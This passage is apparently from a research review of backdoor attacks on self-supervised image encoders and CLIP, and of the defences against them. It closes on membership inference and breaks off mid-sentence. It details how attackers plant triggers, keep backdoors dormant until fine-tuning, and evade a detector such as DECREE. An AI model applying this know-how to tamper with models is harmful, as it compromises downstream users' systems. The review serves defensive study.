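The altered encoder leaves the embeddings of clean images almost unchanged but places triggered images among those of the target class. The user's classifier inherits the backdoor because its training data contain no triggered images from which it could learn to separate them from the target class.

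Jia and colleagues removed the losses one at a time in an attack on STL10, where the full attack succeeded 99.73% of the time. Without L₀, the success rate was 9.48%, about the same as for a clean encoder. Without L₁, the attack succeeded 59.15% of the time, since training can then bring the two embeddings together by moving the reference image out of its class's region. Without L₂, accuracy on clean images fell from about 76% to 50%, and the attack failed too, because the less accurate classifier mislabeled the reference image.

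The attacker can use several reference images in case the user's classifier mislabels one. Three truck photographs from the web gave attack success rates of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23% when used separately. Using all three together gave 99.24%, so the attacker need not know in advance which one the classifier will recognize.

### From small encoders to CLIP

Jia and colleagues first attacked ResNet-18 encoders that they had trained themselves with SimCLR on CIFAR10 or STL10. They then attacked an encoder that Google had pre-trained on ImageNet and the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about 10% of the picture for the small encoders and 5% for the large ones. Each attack used a single reference image:

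| Encoder | Downstream task | Clean accuracy, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 81.84%, 82.27% | 2.79%, 98.64% |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 58.50%, 69.32% | 37.53%, 99.14% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 76.14%, 76.18% | 10.38%, 99.73% |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 76.12%, 76.63% | 1.67%, 95.04% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 55.35%, 65.59% | 46.11%, 97.64% |
| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 86.77%, 86.55% | 12.30%, 98.51% |
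| Google | GTSRB | 76.53%, 78.42% | 5.47%, 98.93% |
| Google | SVHN | 72.55%, 73.77% | 32.28%, 99.93% |
| Google | STL10 | 95.66%, 95.68% | 10.24%, 99.99% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | GTSRB | 82.36%, 82.14% | 5.37%, 99.33% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | SVHN | 70.60%, 70.27% | 20.79%, 99.99% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | STL10 | 97.09%, 96.69% | 10.00%, 99.81% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | GTSRB | 29.83%, 29.84% | 1.96%, 99.82% |
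| CLIP, zero-shot | SVHN | 11.73%, 11.16% | 53.55%, 100.00% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL10 | 94.60%, 92.80% | 10.08%, 99.96% |

The small encoders became about ten points more accurate on SVHN after the attack. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training improved the features for these noisy pictures of house numbers. A user comparing the two encoders on that task would choose the backdoored one. The zero-shot result on SVHN means little because CLIP was hardly better than guessing even before the attack.

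The attack on CLIP used the 50,000 small pictures in CIFAR10 as the attacker's pool and did not need OpenAI's 400 million training pairs. The pool does not have to resemble the original data. With a pool of 10,000 food photographs, the attack on the CIFAR10 encoder succeeded 93.27% of the time on GTSRB and 98.15% on STL10, but only 84.80% on SVHN. One altered encoder can also carry several backdoors. With a different colored square as the trigger for each of three tasks, the success rates were 93.35%, 100% and 100%.

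Tasks with many classes may be harder to attack. The tasks in the table have 10 or 43 classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, ran BadEncoder on Google's encoder with ImageNet as the downstream task. The attack succeeded 73.71% of the time and lowered accuracy by almost five points. Liang and colleagues' adaptation of BadEncoder to CLIP succeeded only 1.38% of the time with a linear probe on ImageNet. The number of classes alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and the adaptation to CLIP may have differed from the original in other ways.

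### More control than data poisoning

*DEFUSE* (2026), which proposes a defense, uses the term "training manipulation" for a setting in which the attacker controls the data, the architecture and the whole training process. This attacker gets a more reliable result than one who can only poison the data. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of attack on CIFAR10, which it used for both pre-training and the downstream task. The two strongest poisoning attacks, CTRL and the trained trigger of Sun and colleagues, succeeded between 62% and 95% of the time, depending on the contrastive method. The paper's own attack, which alters the encoder, succeeded at least 99.99% of the time with all three methods. The size of the gap is uncertain because the poisoning figures match those in the original papers, but later re-tests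 of both poisoning attacks gave very different rates.

Attackers who alter an encoder can also test whether the backdoor works. They can train a few classifiers of their own on public pictures, try the trigger, and start again with a different reference image if it fails. Someone who plants poisoned pictures on the web can't run this test on the victim's actual encoder beforehand. Altering an encoder also takes little computing power. DSBA, an elaborate attack of this kind, took about ten hours on a single GPU, roughly twice as long as BadEncoder.

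Cleaning the pre-training data does not help, because that data may never have contained a trigger. Users instead need to know who made the encoder file and whether anyone has changed it since. If an honest provider publishes a cryptographic hash of the weights, users can recognize an altered copy. A hash does not protect against a dishonest provider, who would publish the hash of the backdoored encoder. Users who cannot trust the source have to inspect the encoder itself, and the detectors that Jia and colleagues tried did not reliably detect encoders backdoored by BadEncoder.

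### Fine-tuning the whole model

In all these experiments, the user froze the encoder. Many users instead fine-tune the whole model, which changes the encoder's weights and can overwrite a backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested this with three networks and six downstream tasks, fine-tuning each model for 20 passes over the data. BadEncoder's success rate was below 10% in 13 of the 18 tests, and below 1% in all six that used a vision transformer. The backdoor still worked in some tests, with a success rate of 81.28% in one that involved recognizing cat and dog breeds.

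Their own attack, TransTroj, succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time in the same 18 tests. They reasoned that a model stops responding to a white square because nothing in the user's data resembles it. They therefore first designed a trigger, a faint pattern over the whole picture, that moved embeddings toward the target class even in the clean model. They then altered the weights to strengthen the effect. The user's pictures of the target class then help preserve the features the trigger relies on. When Wang and colleagues replaced the designed trigger with a plain patch, the success rate on three tasks dropped from nearly 100% to 69%, 11% and 6%.

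This design makes the results harder to interpret. A trigger that works partly on the clean model might fool a classifier built on that model even without tampering. Chen, Gui and colleagues found this when they re-tested a trained trigger from a poisoning attack. Wang and colleagues don't report how often their triggers succeed on clean models, so it is unclear how much of the 91% to 100% success rate comes from the altered weights.

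The three networks had also learned from labeled images, so these tests do not directly show how well BadEncoder works after users fine-tune a self-supervised encoder. Wang and colleagues attacked one self-supervised model, CLIP. After fine-tuning, TransTroj succeeded at least 98.85% of the time on three tasks, but they did not test BadEncoder on CLIP.

An attacker can use one altered model against many tasks. Wang and colleagues put five triggers into a single ResNet-18, each with its own target class, and fine-tuned it separately for five tasks. The success rates ranged from 98.21% to 99.98%. The attacker did not need the users' datasets, but each target class had to exist in the attacked task. The choice of reference image also mattered. With one badly chosen photograph of a dog, the success rate was 6.43%. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the embeddings of ten photographs.

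### From classification to object detection

An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in a picture and labels each one. Many detectors use a pre-trained encoder, so they could inherit its backdoor. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector draws a box around the trigger and labels it as, say, a banana.

Backdoors made for classification mostly failed when the classifier was reused for detection. Liu and colleagues planted seven kinds in image classifiers trained with labels, then built detectors on top of those classifiers. The backdoors worked on nearly all triggered pictures in classification but on fewer than 10% in detection, and often on almost none. Liu and colleagues argue that a classifier processes the whole picture, so it learns to respond to the trigger together with its background. In their account, a detector classifies separate regions,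 and the trigger alone is too weakly linked to the target class.

The Pre-trained Trojan attack strengthens that link in two ways. The trigger has the texture of the target class, and the attacker shows it to the model on a blank white background instead of pasting it onto photographs. With supervised encoders, the attack succeeded 87% to 99% of the time on COCO, a standard detection dataset, depending on the target class. For segmentation, in which the model also marks the exact pixels of each object, the range was 89% to almost 100%.

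The attack was much weaker on a self-supervised encoder. On Google's ImageNet encoder, it succeeded 98.38% of the time in classification but only 37.60% in detection, compared with 0.40% in detection for BadEncoder. With a self-supervised encoder, an attacker cannot train the trigger directly against a label and has to match embeddings, which Liu and colleagues consider harder.

Two features of the setup favored the attacker. The encoder stayed frozen while the detector was trained, so the experiment does not test whether the backdoor survives full fine-tuning. The trigger also looks somewhat like a banana, so a clean detector might label it as one too, and the main results include no clean baseline to rule this out.

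### Less visible triggers

A white square in the corner is easy to spot. Attacks on supervised models have long used subtler triggers, such as slightly warping the image or applying a photo filter, but these work poorly on self-supervised encoders. When Zhang and colleagues used the warping trigger in BadEncoder, the attack succeeded 10.93% of the time on average. With two photo filters, the averages were 21% and 26%.

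They trace this failure to the invariance that contrastive training produces, which makes the encoder ignore a subtle trigger as it ignores other alterations. They also prove a theorem for the extreme case, in which an encoder gives every permitted alteration of a picture exactly the same embedding. If the trigger is one of those alterations, a picture of a goose with the trigger has the same embedding as any other altered copy, so its embedding cannot move toward "truck". The theorem explains why such triggers are hard to plant, but it does not rule them out in practice, because it assumes perfect invariance and an attacker who controls the weights could train some of that invariance away.

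Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a trigger that is barely visible but differs from the alterations used in pre-training. It succeeded 99.09% of the time on average across six combinations of pre-training and downstream data, with no loss of average accuracy. The average on Google's encoder was 98.66%. They judge visibility mainly by formulas for image similarity. Their triggered pictures averaged 0.96 on one common scale, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.84 for pictures with a white square.

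*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) generates a different trigger for each picture, so a defender cannot look for one repeated pattern. Over nine combinations of datasets, the attack's success rate averaged 96.02%, and clean accuracy stayed within three points of the original.

DSBA's average is lower than the 99.09% for the 2025 attack, but the two papers' figures are not comparable, because their results differ widely even for the same attack. Both tested the CTRL trigger inside BadEncoder on some of the same dataset pairs. For an encoder trained on STL10 and used for CIFAR10, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 8.72%, while the DSBA paper reports 62.33%. For CIFAR10 and GTSRB, Zhang and colleagues measured 97.95%, while the DSBA paper reports 63.27%. The DSBA paper also re-ran a 2024 attack by largely the same group as the 2025 one and got only 71% to 87%. Differences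 this large make any ranking of the newer attacks unreliable, though every group found that its own attack worked most of the time.

### Backdoors that wait for the user

A cautious user might test a downloaded model with suspicious patterns before building on it. Some recent attacks try to defeat such tests with a backdoor that stays inactive until the user adapts the model. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) targets users who adapt a model by visual prompting. These users leave the weights unchanged and learn a border of pixels, called the prompt, that they add to every picture. The border adapts the frozen model to the new task, and a fixed table maps the model's classes to the user's.

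The attacker imitates this process in advance. They learn a prompt as the user would, adjust the model so that the prompt and the trigger together produce the target class, and repeat. On CIFAR10, a ResNet-50 altered this way put 98.66% of triggered pictures in the target class once the user had learned a prompt, compared with 12.44% for a clean model. Without a prompt, the altered model put 0.10% of triggered ImageNet pictures in the class tested, the same as a clean model.

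The backdoor did leave other traces. The ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.15% to about 72%. Its accuracy on CIFAR10 with a prompt rose from 51.58% to 91.04%, because the attacker had trained it on labeled pictures from that task. When the attacker used pictures from a similar dataset instead, the attack on a ResNet-18 still succeeded 97.64% of the time, without the suspicious gain in accuracy.

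BadBone requires more knowledge than BadEncoder. The attacker must know the user's task and have labeled pictures for it, and the user must adopt the attacker's table of classes. The main experiments used image classifiers trained with labels. Yang and colleagues expect the method to work on CLIP's image encoder but left testing this to future work.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies the same idea to users who fine-tune every layer of a vision encoder. Some earlier dormant backdoors needed the user to leave certain layers frozen. Here, the attacker simulates full fine-tuning, plants the backdoor and then suppresses it before release, intending the user's own training to reactivate it.

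## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers can defend against these attacks while training an encoder, before adopting a finished one, or while running a system built on it. In their designers' own tests, the better defenses cut most attacks' success rates to a few percent. But they require clean data, a second training run or extra computation on every picture, or they reduce accuracy somewhat. Most also stop only certain kinds of attack.

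### Three tools from supervised learning

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor in a trained classifier. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign any picture to that class. In a clean traffic-sign classifier, the pattern might have to cover a quarter of the picture for every class. If a pattern covering 3% is enough for "speed limit", that class is probably the target of a backdoor. The tool expresses the difference as an anomaly index, and a value above 2 suggests a backdoor.

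While the classifier is in use, STRIP blends each incoming picture with several unrelated clean ones and compares the predictions. Blends of an ordinary picture usually get a variety of labels, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target class even when blended. The spectral signatures method filters a labeled training set. For each class, it finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and discards the pictures that lie farthest along it. These tend to include poisoned pictures, such as stop signs with a trigger and a false "speed limit" label.

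Neural Cleanse, STRIP and spectral signatures all need classes, and an encoder has none. A developer can still run Neural Cleanse or STRIP on a downstream classifier, but spectral signatures examines training data one class at a time, which isn't possible with unlabeled data. Across the whole collection, the direction of greatest variation would mostly reflect differences between kinds of object rather than between clean and poisoned examples.

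In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on three classifiers that shared one encoder, which had a BadEncoder backdoor aimed at the digit one in SVHN. The anomaly index was 2.18 for the SVHN classifier, but only 1.23 for STL10 and 1.49 for GTSRB. Neither STL10 nor GTSRB contains the target class, so their low values are not really errors. But someone vetting an encoder for general use would have to guess which task the attacker had in mind. Even for SVHN the index barely passed the threshold, and Jia and colleagues, who had also tried Neural Cleanse on BadEncoder, judged it insufficient. Spectral signatures cannot help here, because BadEncoder leaves no poisoned training set to filter.

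MNTD, another detector designed for supervised learning, learns from examples to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Feng and colleagues point out that it would need 2,048 encoders of each kind, and that backdooring a single encoder through contrastive training can take 48 hours. At that rate, training the backdoored encoders alone would take one machine about 11 years.

Contrastive training also removes a clue that supervised defenses rely on. Li and colleagues found that a filter based on the loss misses nearly all of the poisoned images, because the network learns the trigger and the object together. Cutting out the parts of the network that respond to the trigger is also risky, since they may help to recognize the object. However, triggered images still form an unusually dense cluster, which several newer defenses look for.

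### Defenses during training

*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) introduces PatchSearch, which uses clusters in place of the missing labels. It first trains an encoder on the suspect data, including any poisoned pictures, and sorts the embeddings into 1,000 clusters. For a given picture, it finds the 60 × 60 pixel patch that does most to place the picture in its cluster. It then pastes this patch onto 1,000 other pictures and counts how many move to the same cluster. A trigger should move far more of them than an ordinary patch, such as one showing grass.

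Scoring every picture would be slow, so PatchSearch scores two pictures per cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until no clusters are left. It scores only about 6% of the collection this way. PatchSearch then uses the 20 highest-scoring pictures to train a small classifier that finds the rest of the poison, and the developer trains a new encoder on the remaining pictures. In a test with BYOL, about 650 of ImageNet-100's 127,000 pictures were poisoned. PatchSearch removed 1,115 pictures, including 98% of the poisoned ones, so about four in ten removals were harmless pictures.

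The same paper tests a simpler defense, i-CutMix, which pastes a random crop of one training picture onto another and adjusts the loss to the size of the crop. The table shows the share of triggered pictures from other classes that ended up in the target class, averaged over ten targets:

| Method and poisoning rate | No defense | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, 0.5% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
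| BYOL, 0.5% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| MoCo v3, 0.5% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| MoCo v3, 1% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

i-CutMix needs no clean data, and it raised accuracy on clean images by about five points with both versions of MoCo and slightly with BYOL. Pasting black boxes or random noise instead of real crops did almost nothing against the backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues believe that the crops force the network to judge the whole picture and not one small patch.

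PatchSearch requires an extra training run, and it can find the poison only if the first encoder has learned the backdoor well. With MoCo v2 the attack was too weak for this, so the researchers used MoCo v3 to clean the data. On a clean dataset, PatchSearch removes about 5% of the pictures, and it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in their test. The method also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects of interest, so it doesn't cover faint patterns like CTRL's.

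Developers can also change how the training software crops pictures. Forcing the two crops of a picture to lie close together nearly stopped CorruptEncoder but lowered accuracy by five points. This localized cropping does not require clean data or a second training run, but it probably does little against CTRL or the original colored-square attack, because those do not depend on separate crops.

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces RoCLIP, a defence for image-caption data that tries to separate a poisoned picture from its false caption before the model links them. The paper reports that early in training, poisoned pairs become similar more slowly than clean ones. RoCLIP keeps a changing pool of captions 2% the size of the dataset. In every third pass over the data, it matches each picture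 with the closest caption in the pool instead of its own. A picture of a deer falsely captioned "truck" is then likely to get a caption about deer, or an unrelated one. RoCLIP also alters the pictures and captions at random, for example by cropping pictures and swapping words for synonyms.

Yang and colleagues trained a small CLIP model on a million image-caption pairs from CC3M. Without the defence, the model gave 15 of 16 targeted photographs the attacker's label, and a patch backdoor worked 78% of the time. With the defence, only two photographs got the attacker's label, and the backdoor never worked. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, a loss of almost a third, although the paper describes zero-shot accuracy as similar. Linear-probe accuracy rose on nine of ten datasets, including from 22.2% to 24.1% on ImageNet.

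The random alterations account for much of the result for the patch backdoor. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, they alone cut its success rate from 42.3% to 0.33%. The patch was always in the top left corner, which random crops often remove, so a randomly placed patch would have been a harder test. RoCLIP's success against triggers that cover the whole picture is better evidence that the defence works. It cut the success rate of a faint overlay from 28% to 0.33% and that of a warping trigger from 43.4% to 0.67%.

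Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFT*, look for the dense cluster while the encoder is still learning. After each pass over the data, they measure how far every embedding is from its k-th nearest neighbor and pick out those with the shortest distances. Clean pictures can also lie in crowded regions, so DIFT compares each candidate x with ten clean examples of every class:

$$\mathrm{MinDist}(x) = \min_{i}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x - a_{i,j} \rVert$$

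Here a_{i,j} is the embedding of the j-th example of class i, and n is 10. A clean picture of a frog is close to the frog examples, so its value is low. Poisoned pictures form a separate cluster and have higher values. DIFT keeps the candidates that look suspicious over repeated passes and adds pictures with similar embeddings. It then trains the encoder to spread all these embeddings apart, and finishes training on the rest of the data.

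At a poisoning rate of 1%, DIFT cut CTRL's success rate from about 98% to about 2% on CIFAR-10 and from 96% to below 1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, with pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the success rate fell from between 49% and 67% to about 5%. Accuracy dropped by at most two points on the two CIFAR datasets and by three to five on ImageNet-100. An older approach, which filters out dense clusters after training and then retrains, left success rates of 37% to 75%. Without DIFT's spreading step, CTRL still succeeded 86.4% of the time against SimCLR on CIFAR-10, even though training had continued without the detected pictures.

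Ten clean pictures per class is a small requirement for a benchmark such as ImageNet-100, where it means 1,000 labeled pictures, but someone training on a web scrape has no list of classes. Zhu and colleagues leave other kinds of self-supervised learning and backdoors added after training to future work.

### Repairing or inspecting a finished encoder

Distillation trains a new encoder, the student, to imitate the suspect one, the teacher, on clean pictures. None of these pictures contains the trigger, so the student has little chance to copy the teacher's response to it. Saha and colleagues tried this on a MoCo v2 encoder after poisoning 1% of ImageNet-100, and Tejankar and colleagues later ran PatchSearch in the same setting:

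| Defense | Clean data needed | Accuracy on clean images | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| Distillation | 25% of the dataset | 44.6% | 38 |
| Distillation | 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
| Distillation | 5% | 32.1% | 54 |
| PatchSearch | None | 49.4% | 50 |

Distillation nearly eliminates the backdoor even with little clean data, but a student model trained on so little data is less accurate. PatchSearch works about as well against the backdoor and preserves accuracy, but it requires access to the training data.

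Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, studied which choices make distillation work. They had 5% of the pre-training data in clean form, or 2,500 CIFAR10 pictures. They first fine-tuned the backdoored encoder on these pictures and used the result as the teacher. As the student, they tried the backdoored encoder itself, an untrained network, and a network that they had trained on the clean pictures beforehand. These are the averages for BadEncoder over GTSRB, SVHN and STL10:

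| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 75.9% | 99.2% |
| Fine-tuned teacher alone | 68.0% | 21.6% |
| Student: backdoored encoder | 69.5% | 27.5% |
| Student: untrained network | 70.2% | 17.5% |
| Student: network trained on clean pictures | 68.8% | 15.3% |

Fine-tuning alone produced most of the drop in attack success, and distilling back into the backdoored encoder made the result slightly worse. The last two rows are better than they look, because Jia and colleagues measured an average baseline of 16.9% on the same three tasks with a clean encoder. A fresh student therefore seems to have lost the backdoor almost entirely. The abstract reports a drop from 80.87% to 27.51%, but this appears to compare an average over two attacks with a result for BadEncoder alone.

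Han and colleagues also tried two pruning methods, which remove the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. These lowered accuracy by 12 and 15 points, compared with 8 for fine-tuning, and still left attack success rates of about 29%. One would expect these results if the same neurons respond to both triggers and objects.

Distillation reduced the success rate of CTRL from 44.05% to 9.68%, and that of DRUPE, a stealthier relative of BadEncoder, from 76.68% to 11.37%. It reduced the success rate of Sun and colleagues' trained trigger only from 52.45% to 40.95%. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because the trigger is more deeply entangled with ordinary features. Another possible reason is that the trigger also works on clean encoders, as the re-test in the Noisy Alignment paper found.

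CleanCLIP, by Bansal and colleagues, repairs a poisoned image-caption model by fine-tuning it on a large clean subset of the pre-training pairs. Besides matching images with captions, it compares images with images and captions with captions. Each encoder therefore learns something that does not depend on the other, which should weaken the false link between trigger and caption. Someone who has only downloaded the model may not have the clean pairs. Yang and colleagues found the method highly ineffective when they applied it during pre-training, although it is meant for models that are already trained.

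A developer may only want to know whether an encoder is safe to use. DECREE, the detector that Feng and colleagues built, adapts the idea behind Neural Cleanse to an encoder without classes. It searches for the smallest pattern that gives all pictures nearly the same embedding. In their example, triggered pictures had an average similarity of 0.99 to one another in a backdoored encoder and 0.29 in a clean one. Let t be the pattern and m the share of each pixel that it replaces. A picture x then becomes x′ = (1 − m)x + mt, and DECREE solves

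$$\min_{m,t}\; \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Mean}_{p,q}\left[\cos\big(f(x'_p),\, f(x'_q)\big)\right] > 0.99$$

The paper's printed formula gives m the opposite meaning, evidently by mistake, since minimizing m would then replace the whole picture. DECREE flags an encoder if the pattern it finds is smaller than 10% of the maximum size, which is roughly 100 fully replaced pixels in a 32 × 32 picture.

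DECREE caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds and needed only unlabeled pictures, which could come from a different dataset than the encoder's own. But the test included only strong backdoors, with a success rate of at least 99% or a high z-score. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DECREE may miss CTRL and the attack of Saha and colleagues. They also tested an attacker who knows about DECREE and trains the encoder to represent triggered pictures less similarly. That encoder escaped detection, and its backdoor still worked 69.9% of the time, down from 99.9%.

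### Checking each picture as it arrives

A backdoored encoder may embed a goose with a trigger as if it were a truck, but an independently trained encoder will still embed it as a goose. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this disagreement to detect attacks. It is named after the hypothesis that large encoders converge on similar descriptions of the world however they are trained. The defender runs every picture through the suspect encoder and through trusted reference encoders, by default the public models DINOv2 and SigLIP2. Another network, trained on clean pictures, computes a score called the energy, which is low when all the embeddings fit the same picture and high when they don't. A second version of this network replaces a suspect embedding with one that agrees with the references.

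A theorem in the paper concerns the ideal energy function E*. If Z_s is the suspect encoder's embedding and Z_r the references' embeddings, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*] \ge I(Z_s; Z_r)$$

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one embedding reveals about the other. The more the encoders have in common, the easier it is to spot a mismatch. "Mismatched" here means embeddings of pictures paired at random. An attacker who only wants buses labeled as trucks would cause a smaller mismatch, which the theorem does not cover.

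Chen and colleagues tested the defence against seven attacks on DINO, a relative of BYOL, and two on CLIP. On DINO, it cut the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised the share of triggered pictures that the classifier labeled correctly from 0.60% to 66.49%, without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. On CLIP, it cut the success rate to zero. The average success rate on DINO without the defence was far higher than several of these attacks reached in their original papers, so the test encoders had unusually strong backdoors, and weaker backdoors might be harder to notice.

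The defence can fail if its reference encoders are backdoored. In a test with four references, the attack succeeded 25.7% of the time when only SigLIP2 was backdoored and 70.3% when both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 were. Backdooring any one of the other three had no effect. Correcting an embedding also takes dozens of network evaluations per picture. A developer who already trusts two good encoders could use one of those instead, so the method makes most sense when a larger system already depends on the suspect encoder.

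*DEFUSE*, from largely the same group, adapts a public image generator, SDXL, to draw a picture from each suspect embedding, then uses DINOv2 to compare the drawing with the original picture. If the generator draws a banana from the embedding of a goose picture, the input probably had a trigger. The comparison has to be about content because an embedding doesn't hold enough detail to reproduce the original pixels. Across seven attacks on CLIP and a ResNet-18 trained with SimSiam, the method caught between 75.5% and 98.0% of the triggered pictures, and 77% to 92% of the pictures it flagged did have a trigger.

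Those figures would be much worse in ordinary use. Detectors that did no better than chance in this test had a precision of about 50%, which implies that about half of the test pictures had triggers. For BadEncoder, DEFUSE's recall of 93.4% and precision of 84.3% then mean that it flagged about 17% of the clean pictures. If only 100 of 10,000 pictures had a trigger, it would catch 93 and also flag about 1,700 harmless ones. DEFUSE also did worse in the paper's own test with 1% poisoned data, where each defense could discard up to 10% of the data. It worked well only against the caption-poisoning attack on CLIP. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean pictures greatly increased the share of poison that DEFUSE found, as it did for PatchSearch, from 23.1% to 98.3% in one case.

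The *DEFUSE* experiments also included an attacker who adds faint noise to a triggered picture to make the drawing resemble the original. In a trial with 50 pictures, this lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.78. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered picture looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Adding random noise to the incoming pictures raised the AUROC to 0.90.

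### Encoders and attacks in the tests

| Defense | What the defender needs | Encoders tested | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, i-CutMix | Control of training | MoCo v2, MoCo v3, BYOL | Colored square |
| Localized cropping | Control of training | MoCo v2 | CorruptEncoder |
| RoCLIP | Control of training | CLIP | Poisoned captions with several triggers |
| DIFT | Control of training, ten labeled pictures per class | SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL | CTRL, colored square, CorruptEncoder |
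| Distillation | Clean pictures | SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL | BadEncoder, DRUPE, colored square, CTRL, trained trigger |
| DECREE | Unlabeled pictures | Contrastive ResNets, CLIP | BadEncoder, poisoned captions |
| Platonic Defense | Trusted encoders, clean pictures | DINO, CLIP | Nine attacks, including BadEncoder and Noisy Alignment |
| DEFUSE | An image generator, a trusted encoder, clean pictures | SimSiam, CLIP | Seven attacks, including BadEncoder and CTRL |

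None of these defences was used to protect an encoder trained with a generative objective. Tejankar and colleagues poisoned a masked autoencoder, which learns by rebuilding hidden parts of a picture, but only to compare it with a defended MoCo v3 encoder. Chen and colleagues used a generatively trained encoder, AIMv2, as one of their trusted references rather than as a possibly compromised encoder.

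Results on small images may not carry over to larger ones. DeDe, an earlier detector that also rebuilds images from embeddings, used 64 × 64 pixel images in its own paper. At 224 × 224 pixels, it performed close to chance against four of the seven attacks in the *DEFUSE* experiments.

Most tests of defences use attacks that were already public, on datasets far smaller than the ones widely used encoders are trained on. Few tests include an attacker who knows the defence and designs the trigger or the training to get around it.

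## What can an encoder reveal about its training data?

An attacker can also learn something from an encoder that nobody has tampered with. Membership inference means working out whether an example was in a model's training data, and the answer can be sensitive. If hospitals jointly pre-train an encoder on images of skin disease, anyone who can show that an image was in the collection learns something about that patient. A photographer could use the same technique to check whether a company had trained on their pictures without permission. Researchers have inferred membership with up to 96.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but only for small encoders trained for more than a thousand passes over the same 10,000 pictures. There is much less evidence for encoders trained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

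### Comparing views of one picture

Most earlier membership attacks targeted classifiers. A classifier outputs a confidence score for each class, and its confidence tends to be higher on pictures it was trained on, so high confidence suggests membership. An encoder outputs no confidence scores, and there is no correct answer to compare its embedding with. *EncoderMI* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2021) tested five existing attacks on contrastive encoders. Treating the embedding as a list of confidence scores was about 50% accurate, and attacking a downstream classifier in the standard way was 47% to 55% accurate. The best of the five, borrowed from work on text, compared the embeddings of different patches of a picture and reached 65% to 69%.

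Their own method relies on the similarity between views that contrastive training rewards. An overfitted encoder, one that fits its training pictures better than new ones, gives more similar embeddings to views of the pictures it has trained on. The attacker makes ten views of a picture x, submits them to the encoder f and, in the simplest version of the attack, averages the 45 similarities between pairs of views:

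$$m(x) = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x^{(i)}),\, f(x^{(j)})\big)$$

If m(x) reaches a threshold, the attacker concludes that x was in the training data. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains a "shadow" encoder on half of their own pictures and holds back the other half. Suppose a threshold of 0.88 separates the two halves with the fewest mistakes. If the target encoder then gives one photograph an average similarity of 0.93 and another 0.81, the attacker concludes that only the first was in the training data. Some mistakes are unavoidable because similarity also depends on what the picture shows. Crops of a clear blue sky look alike, so even an encoder that wasn't trained on the picture would probably give them similar embeddings.

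Liu, Qu and colleagues tested this on MoCo encoders, each trained on 10,000 pictures for 1,600 passes. On CIFAR10, the threshold was right 86.6% of the time, and a small neural network given all 45 similarities was right 91.4% of the time. These figures assume that the attacker knows the kind of training data, the network design and the contrastive method. When the attacker knew none of this, the network was still right 86.2% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, its accuracy ranged from 88.7% to 96.5%, depending on what the attacker knew. The CIFAR10 figures imply that the attack wrongly flagged about one unseen picture in ten, so a positive result for a single photograph would be weak evidence that a company had trained on it.

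The setting favored the attacker. The attack became less accurate as the researchers enlarged the pre-training dataset, because the encoder overfitted less. Stopping training early also reduced the attack's accuracy, but it made downstream classifiers less accurate too.

The same paper applies the attack to OpenAI's CLIP and reports an accuracy of 66% to 75%, which the researchers take as a sign that real-world encoders overfit. The test does not establish this. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so the researchers used pictures from Google and Flickr searches as presumed members. They joined pairs of photographs to make pictures that were certainly not in the training data. Two crops of a joined picture can show unrelated scenes, and their embeddings would then differ whether or not CLIP had trained on the picture. The attack may have learned only to recognize joined pictures.

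### Less membership leakage, more attribute leakage

Half a year before *EncoderMI*, He and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, had compared SimCLR with supervised learning on two privacy risks. One was membership inference. The other was attribute inference, in which an attacker who has only a picture's embedding tries to work out something unrelated to the model's task. They used a set of face photographs, UTKFace, on which the model's task was to classify gender and the attacker's was to infer race from five categories. These are examples of the attacks' accuracy:

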